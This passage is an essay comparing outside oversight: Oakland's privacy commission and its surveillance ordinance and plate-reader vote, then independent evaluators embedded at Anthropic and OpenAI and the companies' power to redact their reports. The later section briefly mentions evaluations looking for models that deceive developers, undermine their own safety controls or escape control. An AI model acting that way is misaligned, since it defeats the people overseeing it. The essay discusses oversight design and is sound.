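A city law in Oakland, California, requires officials to consult outsiders. CityLab (2019) traces the city's Privacy Advisory Commission to a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a planned surveillance hub. The city scaled the plan back after emails revealed an interest in watching protesters. A temporary committee that wrote privacy rules for the centre then recommended a permanent body.

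The commission spent 18 months developing a surveillance ordinance, which the city council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). The law covers tools such as licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that monitors social media. The table is based on the amended version in the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

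| Stage | What city staff must do | What the commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking a grant or bids | Notify the commission's chair first | Support the plan, object, or ask for changes |
| Buying or using something new | Submit an impact report and a use policy | Recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy |
| Every year after approval | Report on uses, data sharing, complaints, breaches and costs | Recommend continuing, changing or stopping |
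| An emergency or very large event | Use the technology first and report afterwards | Discuss what happened and advise the council |

The impact report has to cover the alternatives that staff considered and any problems the product has caused elsewhere. This gives the commission much more information than the summary and list of questions that a researcher typically gives a community advisory board.

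Only the council can approve the technology. Before it does, it must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties are safe, and that no alternative would work as well with less harm. If the commission takes more than 90 days to review a proposal, staff can take it to the council without a recommendation. The commission therefore can't block a purchase by delaying its review, whereas under the Chickasaw Nation's policy a researcher who gets no answer can't publish.

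The ordinance also lets anyone sue to enforce it. A person the city surveils in violation of the ordinance can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays the legal fees if it loses. The council also made non-disclosure agreements void where they conflict with the ordinance, so a supplier can't keep its contract secret from the commission.

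The commission's strongest recorded effect is on which products Oakland is banned from buying. It worked with city staff on the 2021 amendments, which extended an existing ban on face recognition to other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by their gait. The amendments also banned predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The council passed these bans and could repeal them, but until it does, the police can't resubmit such products for approval every year.

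Getting information out of the police has been harder. By 2021 Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate who had led the commission, was suing the city for records he had requested two years earlier. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that he accused the police and the city attorney's office of obstructing the commission's work.

### The plate-reader vote

In October 2025, Oakland's privacy commission voted 4–2 against a new policy for Flock Safety cameras, whose software reads the licence plates of passing cars. The police needed the policy before they could add private camera feeds to their system, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Commissioners worried that other agencies would get the data. Oakland limits its cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, and its police had reportedly shared plate data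 with federal agencies before.

The proposal reached a council committee on November 18. More than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them against it, and the committee split 2–2, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). Another committee then sent the proposal straight to the full council, although many people had expected an amended version to return to the first committee. The council approved it 7–1 on December 16.

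The contract costs $2.25 million over two years and covers 290 plate readers, 40 cameras that officers can point and zoom, and the link to private cameras, according to Piedmont Exedra. The police told the council that plate readers had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 29 guns since July 2024. Before the vote, two council members added terms that further limited data sharing with agencies outside California and required five independent audits. One of them, Rowena Brown, had voted against the contract in committee but voted for it in the council.

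The commission failed to prevent the system's expansion but probably influenced the conditions somewhat, since its objections and the amendments both concerned data sharing. It's hard to say how much credit the commission deserves, because the council also heard from 145 members of the public, and the nearby city of Richmond had just switched off its own Flock cameras.

Two commissioners resigned in November, frustrated that elected officials kept going ahead with surveillance against the commission's advice (Hoodline 2025, which does not name them). I have some sympathy for the council members. Voters can remove them, the ordinance required them to weigh the commission's advice, and they voted in public after hearing it. Axon's board had much better grounds for resigning, because the company had skipped the consultation it had promised.

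Those who lose a vote in Oakland can still go to court. Hofer sued again in November 2025 over the police's handling of license plate data. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that the suit also accuses the police of misleading city leaders about the cost of surveillance products and the alternatives to them. No member of Google's or Axon's board had a similar law to sue under.

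The commission was more agreeable in 2026. On June 4 it endorsed six annual reports on surveillance technology, each by a 5–0 vote. Its minutes record no discussion of four of them, including the drone report. Members found that the benefits of plate readers outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. They also supported letting the police share plate data with the public works department to catch illegal dumping, and asked the police to report the following year on whether the sharing had worked.

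Four weeks later, the commission's agenda included an item on claims that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed Flock data in violation of California law. The claims may prove false, and the report the commission endorsed in June covered 2025. Still, an annual review that relies on what the police choose to report can easily miss misuse by others. Attendance was also low in June, when only five members were present, the minimum for a valid meeting.

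### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require the removal of certain sensitive details.

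OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a more limited arrangement, in which each group works within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the scheme falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

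These evaluators can see far more than Axon's board or Oakland's commission could. Their leverage comes almost entirely from publishing their findings, because the companies still decide what to train and release. Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in those decisions.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed for Anthropic a section of the company's report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. METR found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The published review therefore probably improved the company's argument, but it gave Anthropic no reason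 to hold back a model.

A second example concerns the speed of AI research. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it might plausibly have passed that mark. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one measure, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody without access to the private version could have made that correction. But when METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence for its conclusion.

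### Who edits whose report?

In tribal pre-publication review, a tribe oversees a geneticist by reading the geneticist's manuscript. Redaction by Anthropic and OpenAI looks like the reverse, because the companies read manuscripts written by their overseers.

In both arrangements, whoever is being studied can edit the study, and both have respectable reasons for this. A tribe wants to prevent stigma, and Anthropic says that some of its information could help malicious actors or competitors. On paper, Anthropic has less power over METR's text than some tribes have over a researcher's, since Anthropic can't block a whole report.

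A tribe uses review to make up for a weak position, because the university has the laboratory, the journal contacts and often the samples. An AI company, by contrast, already controls the models, the records and the evaluators' entry to the building. If it can also remove the evidence from a critical report, readers have to take the evaluator's word for the conclusion. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy negotiated by Apollo Research, which may publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under. This helps readers judge how far to trust the published report.

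The evaluators' independence is also open to question. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that it isn't too friendly to find fault. The point about revocation is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in. Axon's board also worked well with its company for about four years, until the company wanted something the board opposed.

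Even a fully independent METR would not be a community board, because no tribe, patient group or neighbourhood elected its evaluators or can recall them. Anthropic chooses evaluators for their expertise in advanced models and their lack of a financial stake, which are sensible criteria for finding out whether a model deceives its developers. The published plans for the OpenAI pilots cover deception, loss of control and the quality of internal tests. An evaluator could work on these topics for months without asking whether a chatbot garbles Cherokee, or whether patients wanted it giving medical advice in their clinic.
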